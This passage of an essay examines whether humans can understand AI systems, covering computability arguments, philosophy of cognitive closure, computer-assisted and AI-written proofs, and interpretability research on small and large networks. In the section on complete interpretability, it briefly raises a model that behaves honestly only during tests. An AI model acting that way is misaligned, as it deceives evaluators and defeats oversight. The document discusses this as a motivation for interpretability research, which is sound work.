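Everyone understands a program that always answers "halts". But to know in every case whether its answer is wrong, a person would have to solve the halting problem, including the case of Antihydra. By this definition, nobody is likely to comprehend this one-line program. Charlesworth says the requirement could be much weaker, and the main step of the proof uses only what A knows about S's answer for S′. In this example, A can easily know that the answer is wrong, because S answers "halts" and S′ therefore runs forever.

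The definition also affects what the theorem means. In his original 2006 paper, Charlesworth described the theorem as being about understanding, but in 2014 he mostly wrote about what A can "correctly deduce". To connect the two, he relies on a remark by the computer scientist Donald Knuth that people do not really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. Someone who disagrees with Knuth could accept the theorem and still deny that it limits understanding in the ordinary sense.

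Charlesworth's theorem applies to A and S of any size, and S′ is only a little longer than S. A person with twice the memory still could not comprehend an exact simulation of themselves. Memory size does matter in the designs version, because a person with a larger memory could understand more designs.

Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* uses similar reasoning to show that an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at the same time, under strict definitions of these terms. A system counts as accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. This result, too, comes from self-reference, not from the number of states or weights in the system.

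### Examples of large and small systems

In the table below, size means the number of bits needed to store a system before it runs. A system counts as understood if people can work out what it will do without running it from start to finish.

| | Understood | Not understood |
|---|---|---|
| Small | The longest-running five-state Turing machine (44 bits), which repeats one short calculation 14 times and halts | Antihydra (56 bits), which nobody has proved will halt or run forever |
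| Large | A file that lists the square numbers in order (one terabyte) | A trillion-weight language model (two terabytes), whose developers can read every weight but do not know most of its algorithms |

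## Whether paper, computers and other people remove the limit

The designs version of the argument is about what a person can keep in their own head. But engineers studying an AI system also write notes, run programs and divide the work among colleagues, which might let them understand designs too large for one brain.

### A finite mind with unlimited paper

The idea that a human mind has finitely many states is much older than Yampolskiy's paper. Turing (1936) assumed it about a person calculating with pencil and paper. He supposed the person's next step depends only on the symbols in front of them and their state of mind. People can take in only so many symbols at a glance, which is why it is hard to tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 without counting the digits. Turing thought the number of states of mind must also be finite, because if there were infinitely many, some would be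 so alike that the person would confuse them.

But he did not think this restricted what a person can calculate, because they can write down whatever they would otherwise have to remember. The automaton with a hundred states failed on long rows of brackets because it had nowhere to keep count. A person with paper can check a row of any length by making a mark for each opening bracket and crossing one out for each closing bracket.

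Turing also showed that a written note can replace the state of mind. He imagined a person who does one step of a calculation, leaves a note explaining how to continue, and then goes away and forgets all about it. When they return, they use the note and the symbols already on the paper to do one more step and write the next note. They could finish a calculation of any length this way without remembering anything between steps.

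The program can be written on the paper too. In the same article, Turing described a universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine. Its tape holds a coded copy of the other machine's table of rules, a record of which row that machine is in, and a copy of that machine's tape. The universal machine looks up the rule for the current row and symbol, makes the change on the copied tape, updates the record and repeats. Imitating a machine with a million rows takes more tape than imitating one with five, but the universal machine's own table stays the same.

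That table can be tiny. In 2009 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published a universal machine with fifteen states and two symbols, though it imitates other machines less directly. It takes about 178 bits to specify, counted in the same way as the five-state machines. Someone who learned its thirty rules could run any program by hand, including one far too long to memorise. The pigeonhole principle still applies, but to the combined states of the person and the paper, and adding paper always increases the number of states.

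### Running a program without understanding it

Turing's forgetful worker may have no idea what the calculation is about. According to Calculemus' *CT thesis*, a procedure counts as mechanical only if it "demands no insight or ingenuity" from the person carrying it out. Turing wanted to describe this kind of procedure, so his result is about what people can calculate and doesn't show that they can understand what they calculate.

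Suppose a network uses each of its trillion weights once to produce a token. A person doing one multiplication every ten seconds would need about 317,000 years to compute that token by hand. Even after doing every step correctly, they would probably know no more about why the network produced that token than someone who had read it off a screen.

The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and Searle says the man does not understand the conversation. Some critics reply that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, though the man does not. Even if they are right, their reply would not help engineers who want to understand an AI system. If running a system were enough to understand it, the computer that runs the AI would already understand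 it, and the engineers would be no better off.

Notes might still count as part of a person's mind in some cases. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a man with Alzheimer's disease who always carries a notebook, and looks up a museum's address in it, believes that the museum is there just as much as someone who remembers the address. If they are right, B includes the notebook, and a person can raise B by using a bigger notebook. But the man can read the address in a second and act on it, and nobody could use a two-terabyte list of weights that way.

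Notes help most with the limit on memory. Someone who has read two long specifications that differ in one line can go back to page 12 to check which is which. But they still have to read the page, and having more paper does not make them read faster. So if only what reaches the person's head counts as understanding, paper could raise B from Landauer's 10^9 bits to the roughly 2.5 × 10^10 that a person takes in over a lifetime, but not much further.

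### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that these limits of memory and speed are the only ones people have. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls humans universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. If aliens understood more than people only because they thought faster or remembered more, people could catch up by using computers. Deutsch says that claiming aliens could have a kind of understanding that no amount of computing could give people amounts to claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

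This contradicts Yampolskiy less than it seems to. Some amount of memory would be enough to hold any given finite design, as Deutsch's view requires, but the designs version is only the claim that no fixed amount is enough for every design, which is also true. A person whose memory kept growing could eventually hold any particular design, but at every stage there would be others too large to hold.

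The harder question is whether more memory and speed would be enough for understanding. Turing's result supports the first half of Deutsch's argument, since a person with paper could in principle simulate an alien's brain. But that person would be like the man in the Chinese room, carrying out the alien's thoughts without having them. Deutsch's argument also requires that people can always turn what the alien knows into an explanation they understand. He can point to many ideas, such as negative numbers, that once seemed impossible to grasp and that students now learn at school. But people did manage to form all these ideas, so we can't use them to determine whether there are others that people never will.

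Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a version of Deutsch's idea for AI systems. A machine may use some unfamiliar concepts that people could learn with effort or a good explanation. It may also use concepts that cannot be translated into human terms, which they call alien concepts. If a network relied heavily on alien concepts, researchers could not explain it, however good their tools were.

Their strong principle of explanatory optimism holds that people can understand whatever matters to the behaviour of any intelligence that has implicit explanatory knowledge and belongs to a certain explanatory complexity class. The weak principle holds that people can understand most of such an intelligence's important behaviour. Implicit explanatory knowledge here means that a network which has learned to handle new cases contains explanations in its internal workings, even though nobody has put them into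 words. Explanatory complexity classes are meant to group intelligences that can understand and explain one another, much as any universal Turing machine can imitate any other.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's strong principle requires only that people could understand such an intelligence given enough time, concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. The counting argument doesn't refute this principle, because it is about what one brain can hold and doesn't show that the parts that don't fit are important.

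They call the weak principle a precondition of interpretability research because it is unclear how the research could proceed if people could not understand most of a model's concepts. A convincing argument against the principle should lead researchers to consider working on something else. If the principle is true, people could eventually learn whatever machines discover, instead of living in a world built on knowledge that no human has.

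Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument that either principle is true, and they leave the explanatory complexity classes for later work to define. This gap is serious because if the relevant class contains only systems that people can understand, the strong principle is true by definition and gives no information about real networks. Calling the weak principle a precondition of all interpretability research also seems too strong. Someone who only wants to know whether a model contains a secret password might find out even if most of the model's other concepts were alien.

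### Thoughts that no human can think

Several philosophers have argued that human minds are limited in the kinds of concepts they can form, as well as in how much they can hold. In 1989 Colin McGinn defined a mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts can never enable it to grasp that property or theory. Rats are closed to some things that monkeys can grasp, and monkeys to some things that people can. McGinn thinks people are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. We know about consciousness through introspection, which does not show us the brain, and about the brain through the senses, which do not show us consciousness. He argues that neither can give us a concept that connects the two.

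Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which may be permanently beyond them. A rat can learn many mazes, but it will never learn one that requires turning right at every prime-numbered junction. In Chomsky's view, a capacity that makes some kinds of knowledge easy to acquire will also make others impossible, just as the genes that let an embryo grow arms and legs also keep it from growing wings. Jerry Fodor argued similarly in 1983 that if a mind's inborn structure restricts which concepts it can form, there will be thoughts it cannot think.

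This kind of limit has little to do with size. The rat would fail just as surely in a maze with only twenty junctions. A larger memory might not help it, and a notebook would not either. If people are unable to grasp some concept in the same way, that concept could appear even in a network small enough to print on one page.

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) gives several reasons to think that people have limits of this kind. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given our ancestors only the abilities that helped them survive on the savannah. An ability that was useless there but necessary for a complete science would probably never have evolved. Writing, computers and culture have greatly enlarged the abilities people started with, but Wolpert doubts that they have added new kinds of ability.

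He also offers a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Every other species that has ever lived lacked the abilities needed to understand physical reality fully, so humans probably lack them too. By Laplace's rule of succession, if a billion out of a billion species lacked these abilities, the odds would be about a billion to one that the next species would lack them too. But the same reasoning would show that humans almost certainly cannot do algebra, because no other species can. The argument treats humans as a random draw from all species, when we already know that their cognitive abilities are unusual.

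Wolpert points out that every proof people have ever written is a finite sequence of statements, and every statement is a finite sequence of symbols from a finite set. Human language has the same form, and he doubts that a tool people developed for talking to one another happens to suit the deepest structure of reality. An ant that could describe the world only in pheromone trails might make the same assumption about them. Mathematicians do study infinitely long sentences, but they define them and reason about them in finite ones. Wolpert accepts that his own essay is a finite string of symbols, and so may miss something that would refute it. He replies that mathematicians trust their theorems even though they can't prove that their axioms are free of contradictions.

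Whatever its merits in physics, this argument is weaker for AI systems. A digital AI system is a finite string of symbols, so people can write down its whole design in the form that Wolpert finds limiting. He also predicts that people won't be able to work out what networks of AI systems will do once the systems trade with each other through automatically enforced contracts, because such contracts can run any program. But that limit follows from Turing's halting problem, which limits the AI systems in the same way.

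In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram expects differences of degree more than Wolpert does. He thinks that brains cope with the world by finding regularities that let them skip most of the detail, and that concepts are names for these regularities. A human language has around 30,000 common words, but a neural network may form millions of concepts, most of which have no word in any language. A larger brain could presumably hold more concepts, keep more items in working memory than the five to seven that people can, and build further abstractions on the ones it already had.

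The lack of a word does not make a concept alien, because people invent new words all the time. Wolfram says that education is sometimes enough to reach a higher level of abstraction, and that the new abstractions he comes to understand usually turn out to involve familiar patterns of reasoning. In his experience, people learning his programming language spend months or years getting used to many particular cases before they can use the more general constructs, and they usually move up only one level at a time. But he suspects that some abstractions require more capacity than a human brain has. A bigger mind could presumably give us a simplified account of its thoughts, but we might understand only fragments, like a dog that hears people discussing philosophy and recognizes an occasional "sit" or "fetch".

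He also gives an example of a tool that makes up for a limit without removing it. People never managed to fly quadcopters until digital controllers did most of the flying. A pilot with such a controller can fly one easily, but still could not do what the controller does.

The philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry reply to McGinn in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). They say that McGinn argues only that we can't grasp the correct theory of something intuitively, but concludes that we can't represent it at all. For example, physicists can write down quantum mechanics and use it to make extremely accurate predictions, although many of them say that nobody really understands it. In a later paper with Taner Edis, Boudry and Vlerick add that scientists supplement their brains with notation, metaphors, instruments and each other, and can combine these in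 endless new ways. They argue that anyone who calls a problem a permanent mystery would have to show that no combination will ever help.

This reply works well for science but less well for interpretability research. Researchers can already represent an AI system perfectly, since they have all its weights, but they don't grasp it. So even if Vlerick and Boudry are right that people can represent anything, AI systems might still be permanently beyond human understanding in the sense that matters here.

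### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematicians have faced this problem since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They showed that if some maps needed five colours, the smallest of these would have to contain at least one of 1,936 arrangements of regions. They also showed that it could not contain any of them, because one could shrink the map, colour the smaller version with four colours and then extend the colouring to the original. This second part needed the computer, because a ring of 14 regions around an arrangement can have 199,291 essentially different colourings. The whole job took about 1,200 hours.

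The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that this was not a proof in the traditional sense. A mathematician can survey an ordinary proof, checking each step from beginning to end, and nobody could do that here. People who accept the theorem, he said, are relying on something like an experiment, with the computer as the apparatus. Paul Teller replied the following year that being able to survey a proof helps people check it but isn't part of what makes it a proof.

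Later work has mostly answered the worry about reliability. In 1997 four mathematicians reduced the number of arrangements to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof that the Coq program had checked. But William Thurston, a Fields Medal winner, had written in 1994 that the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true, and reflected people's wish to understand why it was true. Mathematicians understand the strategy of the proof very well, but they don't have a reason, short enough to think through, why the computer succeeds in all 633 cases.

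The classification of finite simple groups raises a different difficulty, because people wrote nearly all of the proof by hand. These groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, somewhat as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. They form 18 infinite families, plus 26 exceptions. The proof runs to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles, by about a hundred mathematicians. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one part turned out to be unfinished. Many mathematicians had been relying on the theorem by the time Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004, with two books totalling about 1,200 pages.

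One could say that the mathematical community understands this proof even if no single member does. The philosopher John Hardwig discussed a similar case in 1985, a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. He suggested that either people can know things based on evidence that only others have, or the group knows something that none of its members know.

Groups help with storage. Dividing a single design among several people adds a full share of bits for each person, whereas letting 100 billion people each cover a different set of designs added only 37 bits to the threshold. Between 600 and 700 people reading for 80 years without a break could together take in all the weights of a trillion-weight model, but each would know only a fraction of a percent of it. If some behaviour depended on weights that different people had read, they would have to tell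 each other about those weights, and talking is no faster than reading. The gap in the classification also shows that a group can believe it has a complete explanation when it doesn't.

The years of training that each part requires are a more likely obstacle to one person learning the classification than its size. At 3,000 characters a page and a generous five bits per character, 10,000 pages contain about 1.5 × 10^8 bits, less than Landauer's estimate of what an adult remembers.

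### Mathematics written by an AI system

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but have learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research. He expects the proof to help the field after serious rewriting.

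By the same generous estimate, 166 pages contain about 2.5 million bits, or 1/400 of Landauer's figure. A mathematician could in principle memorise the whole proof, so the counting argument doesn't explain why the proof is hard to understand. It may use unfamiliar ideas or be badly written.

On 6 October OpenAI released another 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The most celebrated result is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to how the prime numbers are distributed. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Roberts quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a human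 who proved this result would win an instant Fields Medal.

According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics*, about 300 of the results come with proofs that a computer can check, many of them in Lean, a program similar to Coq. This seems to have made those results more reliable. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, says that OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs. A machine-checked proof can make mathematicians confident that a theorem is true, provided that the formal statement means what they think it means, but it need not help them understand why the theorem is true.

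The first reactions suggest that many of the papers are hard to learn from. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. Tom's Hardware reports that some researchers found nonsensical explanations in the papers, and that mathematicians may be unable to build on results when they don't know how the model arrived at them. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields medallists had already warned, in an open letter after the Navier–Stokes announcement, that the rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics.

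These comments come from the first days after the release, and mathematicians often need months or years to absorb an important proof by a human author. It would be surprising if they already understood hundreds of new ones. Roberts found excitement as well as alarm, since the results advance many fields and may help with future breakthroughs. So far nobody seems to have identified an idea in any of the papers that people cannot form.

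### Holding the whole in one mind

Paper and computers remove most of the limits on what people can store and how fast they can calculate. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can look up any of them and compute the output for any input without memorizing any numbers. But these tools don't make people learn much faster. If a computer searches two terabytes and shows an engineer the one page that matters, the engineer knows that page but has to trust the program about the rest.

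Whether this is enough depends partly on how the system is organised. No engineer knows where all the billions of transistors in a modern computer chip are. But transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form larger units, and an engineer can use a short description of each unit without thinking about what is inside. Suppose a system has 1,000 parts, each made of 1,000 smaller parts, and there is a one-page description of the whole system and of every part, large or small. To understand what any of the million smallest parts does, a person needs to read only three pages, covering that part, the larger part that contains it and the whole system. If every small part could affect every other in its own way, there would be about 500 billion pairs to consider, and no such summary would work.

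Even with the chip, people can disagree about whether anyone understands the whole. An engineer who can explain any part and how it fits with its neighbours seems to understand the chip by most ordinary standards. Someone who thinks full understanding means having everything in mind at once would disagree, however much paper the engineer had, because a person can still think about only a few things at a time.

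It is even harder to settle whether there are concepts that people can never form. If researchers fail to understand part of a network, that part may contain an alien concept, or they may not yet have found a good way to explain it. The Navier–Stokes proof is in this position now. If mathematicians rewrite it in a form they can teach, it did not depend on any idea beyond them. If they were still failing after fifty years, with a proof short enough to memorise, that would be some evidence for McGinn's kind of limit, but someone might still find a clearer explanation later.

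## How much of real neural networks researchers have understood

Researchers understand almost completely how a few tiny neural networks perform their tasks, but they can explain only a small part of what a large language model does. The tiny networks are a good test of the counting argument because a person could read every weight in some of them in an afternoon. If an explanation of such a network still has gaps, the limits of human memory can't be the reason.

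### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but it has only one layer and about 226,000 weights. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

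The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on questions it hadn't been trained on. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of those right too. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

Nobody had programmed a method of addition into the network. Nanda and colleagues found that it turns each of the two numbers, a and b, into an angle, like the position of a hand on a dial with 113 marks. It then combines the angles using school trigonometry identities, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, to get the angle for the sum. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is a multiple of 2π/113, so the right answer gets the highest possible score.

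With only one dial, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one, so the network adds up the scores from five dials that turn at different speeds. For example, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998 out of a possible 1 on a dial that turns 14 times as the number goes from 0 to 113, but −0.99 on a dial that turns 35 times.

Nanda and colleagues checked this by deleting parts of the network's calculation. Deleting the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. A formula with five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs, and replacing those outputs with the formula's reduced the error on test questions. The remaining 5% therefore doesn't seem to help the network add. They also found that the network builds the circular method gradually while it still relies on memorised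 answers. The sudden jump comes later, when training removes the memorised answers.

Other researchers found that changing the training settings could lead such networks to add in a different way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm that covers the different versions.

Multiplication looked much harder for several years. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) predicted that other operations would be challenging to analyze exactly. When researchers split a multiplication network into frequencies in the same way, the network seemed to use nearly all of them, which suggested that its method had no short description.

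*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers studying networks that multiply had been using frequencies that suit addition. On a clock with a prime number of hours, every number except zero is a power of one fixed number, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. On a clock with seven hours, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. This is correct because 2 × 6 is 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. If researchers arrange the numbers by exponent before looking for frequencies, they find that the network uses only a few and that it multiplies by adding exponents.

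### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

It is easy to think you understand a network when you have left out something important. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests an explanation by turning it into a proof that the network answers at least a certain share of questions correctly. Trying every input would also prove this and requires no understanding, but it takes a very long time. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to deal with many inputs at once, so their proof should be shorter.

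Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention (influence on the output) as the number one below it, then copies the number that gets the most attention. If the largest number is 40 and the next largest is 37, 40 gets about 41 times as much attention as 37.

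The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on each network. The table gives average results for four of them, with proof length measured in arithmetic operations.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.9% |
| Analyse the network's main parts separately | 3.4 × 10^7 | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of attention to group inputs together | 2.1 × 10^6 | 70.2% |
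| Also use a cheaper approximation of attention | 2.1 × 10^6 | 31.6% |

A fairly basic understanding of the network makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it can guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by 25 more points, although the networks themselves are just as accurate as before.

Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof about copying very much. They could describe what the network does in this step, but apparently not how it copies 64 different numbers through only 32 internal dimensions. The other obstacle was the small errors, with no visible pattern, that come from replacing each table of weights with a simpler one. These errors mostly cancel out in the real network, but a proof has to allow for the worst case unless it includes a reason why they cancel.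 For example, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs usually add up to about 10, but they could add up to 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified all the tables involved in attention this way, the guarantee became worthless.

They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors cancel. If they are right, a larger memory would not help much. One of these networks has only 8,320 weights, or about 133,000 bits at 16 bits each, which a person taking in 10 bits per second could read in less than four hours.

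Proofs can also help people choose between rival explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) examined the task on which two teams had contradicted each other. The network receives two ways of rearranging a set of objects and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Wu and colleagues found structure in the weights that both teams had missed. For networks that rearrange five objects, they could not get a useful guarantee of accuracy from either of the earlier explanations. Using their own explanation, they proved that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate, in a third of the time it takes to try every input.

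This is a clear improvement, but more than half the networks still lack such a guarantee, even though all of them learned the same task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless consider compact proofs promising because these proofs test several qualities of an explanation together, including its accuracy and simplicity.

### Language models with very few connections

Predicting text has no known mathematical structure like that of clock arithmetic, so researchers have less idea what to look for in a language model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero during training, to try to make the models easier to understand. In the most extreme models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

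They then chose 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could do each one. To test a circuit, they froze the rest of the network at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has only nine connections. One unit detects quotation marks and another registers whether they are single or double. Later in the network, an attention mechanism finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end.

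Another task was to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, rather than counting them exactly, and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model leave out a bracket. When they tested this, the model made the error. So did ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that they use a similar method.

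Gao and colleagues predicted a mistake by the network before they had seen it, which is good evidence of understanding. But they interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. At that rate, one person working 250 days a year would need about 4,000 years to interpret a million circuits.

The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. They have tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translations between the two at each layer, so that people can learn about the ordinary model by studying the sparse one. So far they have used this method to change some simple behaviours of a four-layer model.

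*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually. This was not true of ordinary models, in which one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

### What researchers can see in large models

For large models, researchers often use sparse autoencoders. These are extra networks that learn to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items, called features, from a list of millions. Many features correspond to something familiar, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

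But the description is incomplete. In 2024 Anthropic built autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet with up to 34 million features, which left up to 35% of the variation in activity at one layer unexplained. That year OpenAI built an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. When OpenAI replaced the original activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. So the activity that the features leave out affects the model's predictions, unlike the missing 5% in the addition network, which was just noise.

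In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a related method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces particular answers. They replaced parts of the model with more readable components and drew "attribution graphs", which show how features affect one another as the model produces the next word. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas become active and help produce the answer "Austin". When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum and another works out that its last digit is 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

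Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they said, they had found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Gao and colleagues add that these graphs do not fully explain why the model attends to some words and not others. They also say that an earlier method, which builds circuits directly from autoencoder features, needs thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour.

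A graph also describes how the model processed one prompt, so a different prompt needs a new graph. Nanda's account of addition, by contrast, covers every question the network could receive. Researchers have so far explained particular answers from large models, but they have no comparable account of a whole model.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A network might also use concepts that people don't have. In a 2025 study in PNAS, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguish the moves it prefers from worse alternatives. They kept the patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that another chess network could learn from examples.

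Four grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, without any description of the concepts in words, and finally they tried to solve new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, although some improved much more than others.

At least some of the concepts AlphaZero uses therefore seem to be new to very strong players but possible for them to learn. However, the sample of four players was very small, and without a comparison group it is hard to know how much of their improvement came from practice. Schut and colleagues had also already removed the patterns that another network could not learn, so the study provides little evidence about whether AlphaZero uses other concepts that nobody could teach. A player can also learn to find the right move without being able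 to explain it, so the grandmasters may have met the standard of prediction but not the stricter ones.

### Whether to aim for a complete account

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to reverse engineer large models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from this goal to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team, led by Nanda, who also led the work on addition, now starts from a particular safety problem, tries simple methods first and measures whether they help. Earlier that year, the team had found that sparse autoencoders were worse than a much simpler classifier at recognising harmful requests.

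Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in a May 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They compare AI systems to weather and brains, which scientists don't expect to explain by listing every small mechanism. They doubt that anyone could compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation a person could grasp, and would rather study larger patterns in a model's activity. Their doubt about compression has the same weakness as Yampolskiy's argument, because a large file can have a short description.

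Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models, defended the complete approach in 2025, arguing that when two explanations predict the same behaviour, people may have to look at the mechanism to decide between them. For example, an honest model and one that only behaves honestly during tests could give the same test answers. He also thinks the field is making measurable progress, since researchers keep finding simpler circuits that pass stricter checks.

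The two sides are closer in practice than their announcements suggest. Gao and colleagues write that their method cannot fully interpret the most capable models. They suggest, among other things, training sparse models on narrow but important behaviours such as deception, a proposal DeepMind's team could also accept. A team can also give up on a complete account because the work is too slow, without believing that such an account is impossible.

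### Several explanations that fit equally well

A network may have several explanations, although people usually talk about finding *the* explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with about 25 adjustable numbers to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

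They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. They then described what each unit does using simple logical operations such as "and" and "or". Each circuit had more than 500 consistent descriptions on average, for a total of over 45,000. They also tested whether the network follows either of two methods, one that computes "A or B, and not both" and one that computes "A and not B, or B and not A". Both passed a test of whether changing a step of the method has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. In all, there were 159 ways to match the methods to parts of the network.

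Larger networks made the problem worse. When each hidden layer grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations that started from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks trained on up to four tasks at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues admit that large language models may be different, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can also find several circuits for the same language model behaviour, depending on how they look for them.

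Some of this variety may come from weak tests. Deleting the rest of a network can show that a circuit is sufficient on its own, but not that the complete network relies on it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is one ideal explanation, which matches the network's activity at every layer. Among candidates that seem to fit, they would prefer those that are simple, hard to adjust after the fact and successful at predicting new results. But in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity did not narrow the candidates to a single explanation.

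For some purposes, it does not matter that a network has more than one explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that give the same predictions, and all the explanations of the "exclusive or" network agree about its four possible inputs. The problem is more serious in a large model, where researchers can test only a tiny fraction of the inputs and two explanations may disagree about the rest.

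### The difficulty of finding a circuit

Even if a small circuit exists, it may be hard to find. A network of 100 units has about 1.3 × 10^30 possible subsets, far too many to check one by one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that the search is NP-hard for many kinds of circuit. This means that no known method stays fast in every case as networks grow, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The search remains hard even when the number of layers is limited. For several of these problems, including finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, there is no fast way to get a good approximation either.

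Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every input is even harder than finding one that matches it on a given input. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits look right on the data researchers used to find them but fail on other data.

Other searches are easy. A computer can quickly find units that respond to one set of inputs and not to another. It can also find a circuit that reproduces the network's answer to a given input, and identify one unit that the circuit needs. The circuit may contain many unnecessary units, but researchers still learn one place where they can intervene.

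These results concern the worst case, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The results also concern finding a circuit rather than understanding it. Once someone proposes a circuit for a given input, a computer can check it quickly, and if it has only nine connections, a person may understand it within minutes. The search is hard for machines as well as people, so the difficulty does not come from any limit of the human brain.

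### Why the accounts remain partial

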